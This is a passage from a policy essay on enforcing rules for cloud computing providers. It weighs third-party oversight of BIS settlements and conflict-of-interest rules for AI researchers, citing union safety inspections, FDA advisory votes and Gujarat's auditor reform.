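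Workplace safety offers some evidence that third parties can improve enforcement, since trade unions often play that role. In 1991, the economist David Weil found that unionised American workplaces were more likely to get a safety inspection than comparable ones without a union, and paid higher penalties for violations. Union members have a personal stake in safety because dangerous machines might injure them. Cloud computing has no equivalent group, and a non-profit organisation taking on the role would have to find people with the time, technical knowledge and security clearances to take part. It would also need funding, perhaps through grants like those Canada's energy regulator gives to participants.

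Giving such a group the right to sue would be risky, because court cases could expose innocent customers' secrets or let a zealous group harass a lawful provider. It seems worth trying a limited version, in which BIS lets two or three cleared representatives read settlement files and object before it agrees a penalty. They would be well placed to notice if BIS kept treating serious breaches as ordinary ones, which no auditor inside a data centre would see.

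### How strict should conflict rules be?

In 2007, Congress ordered the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to grant fewer exemptions from its conflict-of-interest rules to outside advisers with financial ties to drug companies. The agency then had trouble filling its advisory committees, and in 2012 Congress removed the cap on exemptions.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter later studied the votes of nearly 1,400 members of these committees. Those with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted in its favour about 63 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 52 per cent. Members with ties to competitors as well showed no such bias. This suggests that a rule against ties to the company under inspection would bring most of the benefit of a rule against all industry ties, while excluding far fewer people.

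Suppose 200 AI researchers could judge a disputed claim about a cloud workload, and 140 of them have worked for or taken money from at least one of the four largest providers. If those 140 have ties to 1.5 providers on average, each provider would have ties to about 53 researchers. A ban on any industry tie would leave 60 people, while a ban on ties to the provider in question would leave about 147. Current employees and shareholders of a rival should still be ineligible, since they would gain from a finding against a competitor.

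Since only a few tasks need AI researchers, BIS could ban all recent industry ties for people who gather evidence and accept some past ties among the researchers who interpret it. Those researchers could give written opinions, with their ties stated at the top, and leave the decision to an official. Better pay would also help. Auditors in Gujarat's reformed scheme had to work more honestly, but they were paid nearly twice the usual fee, and more applied than the scheme could use.
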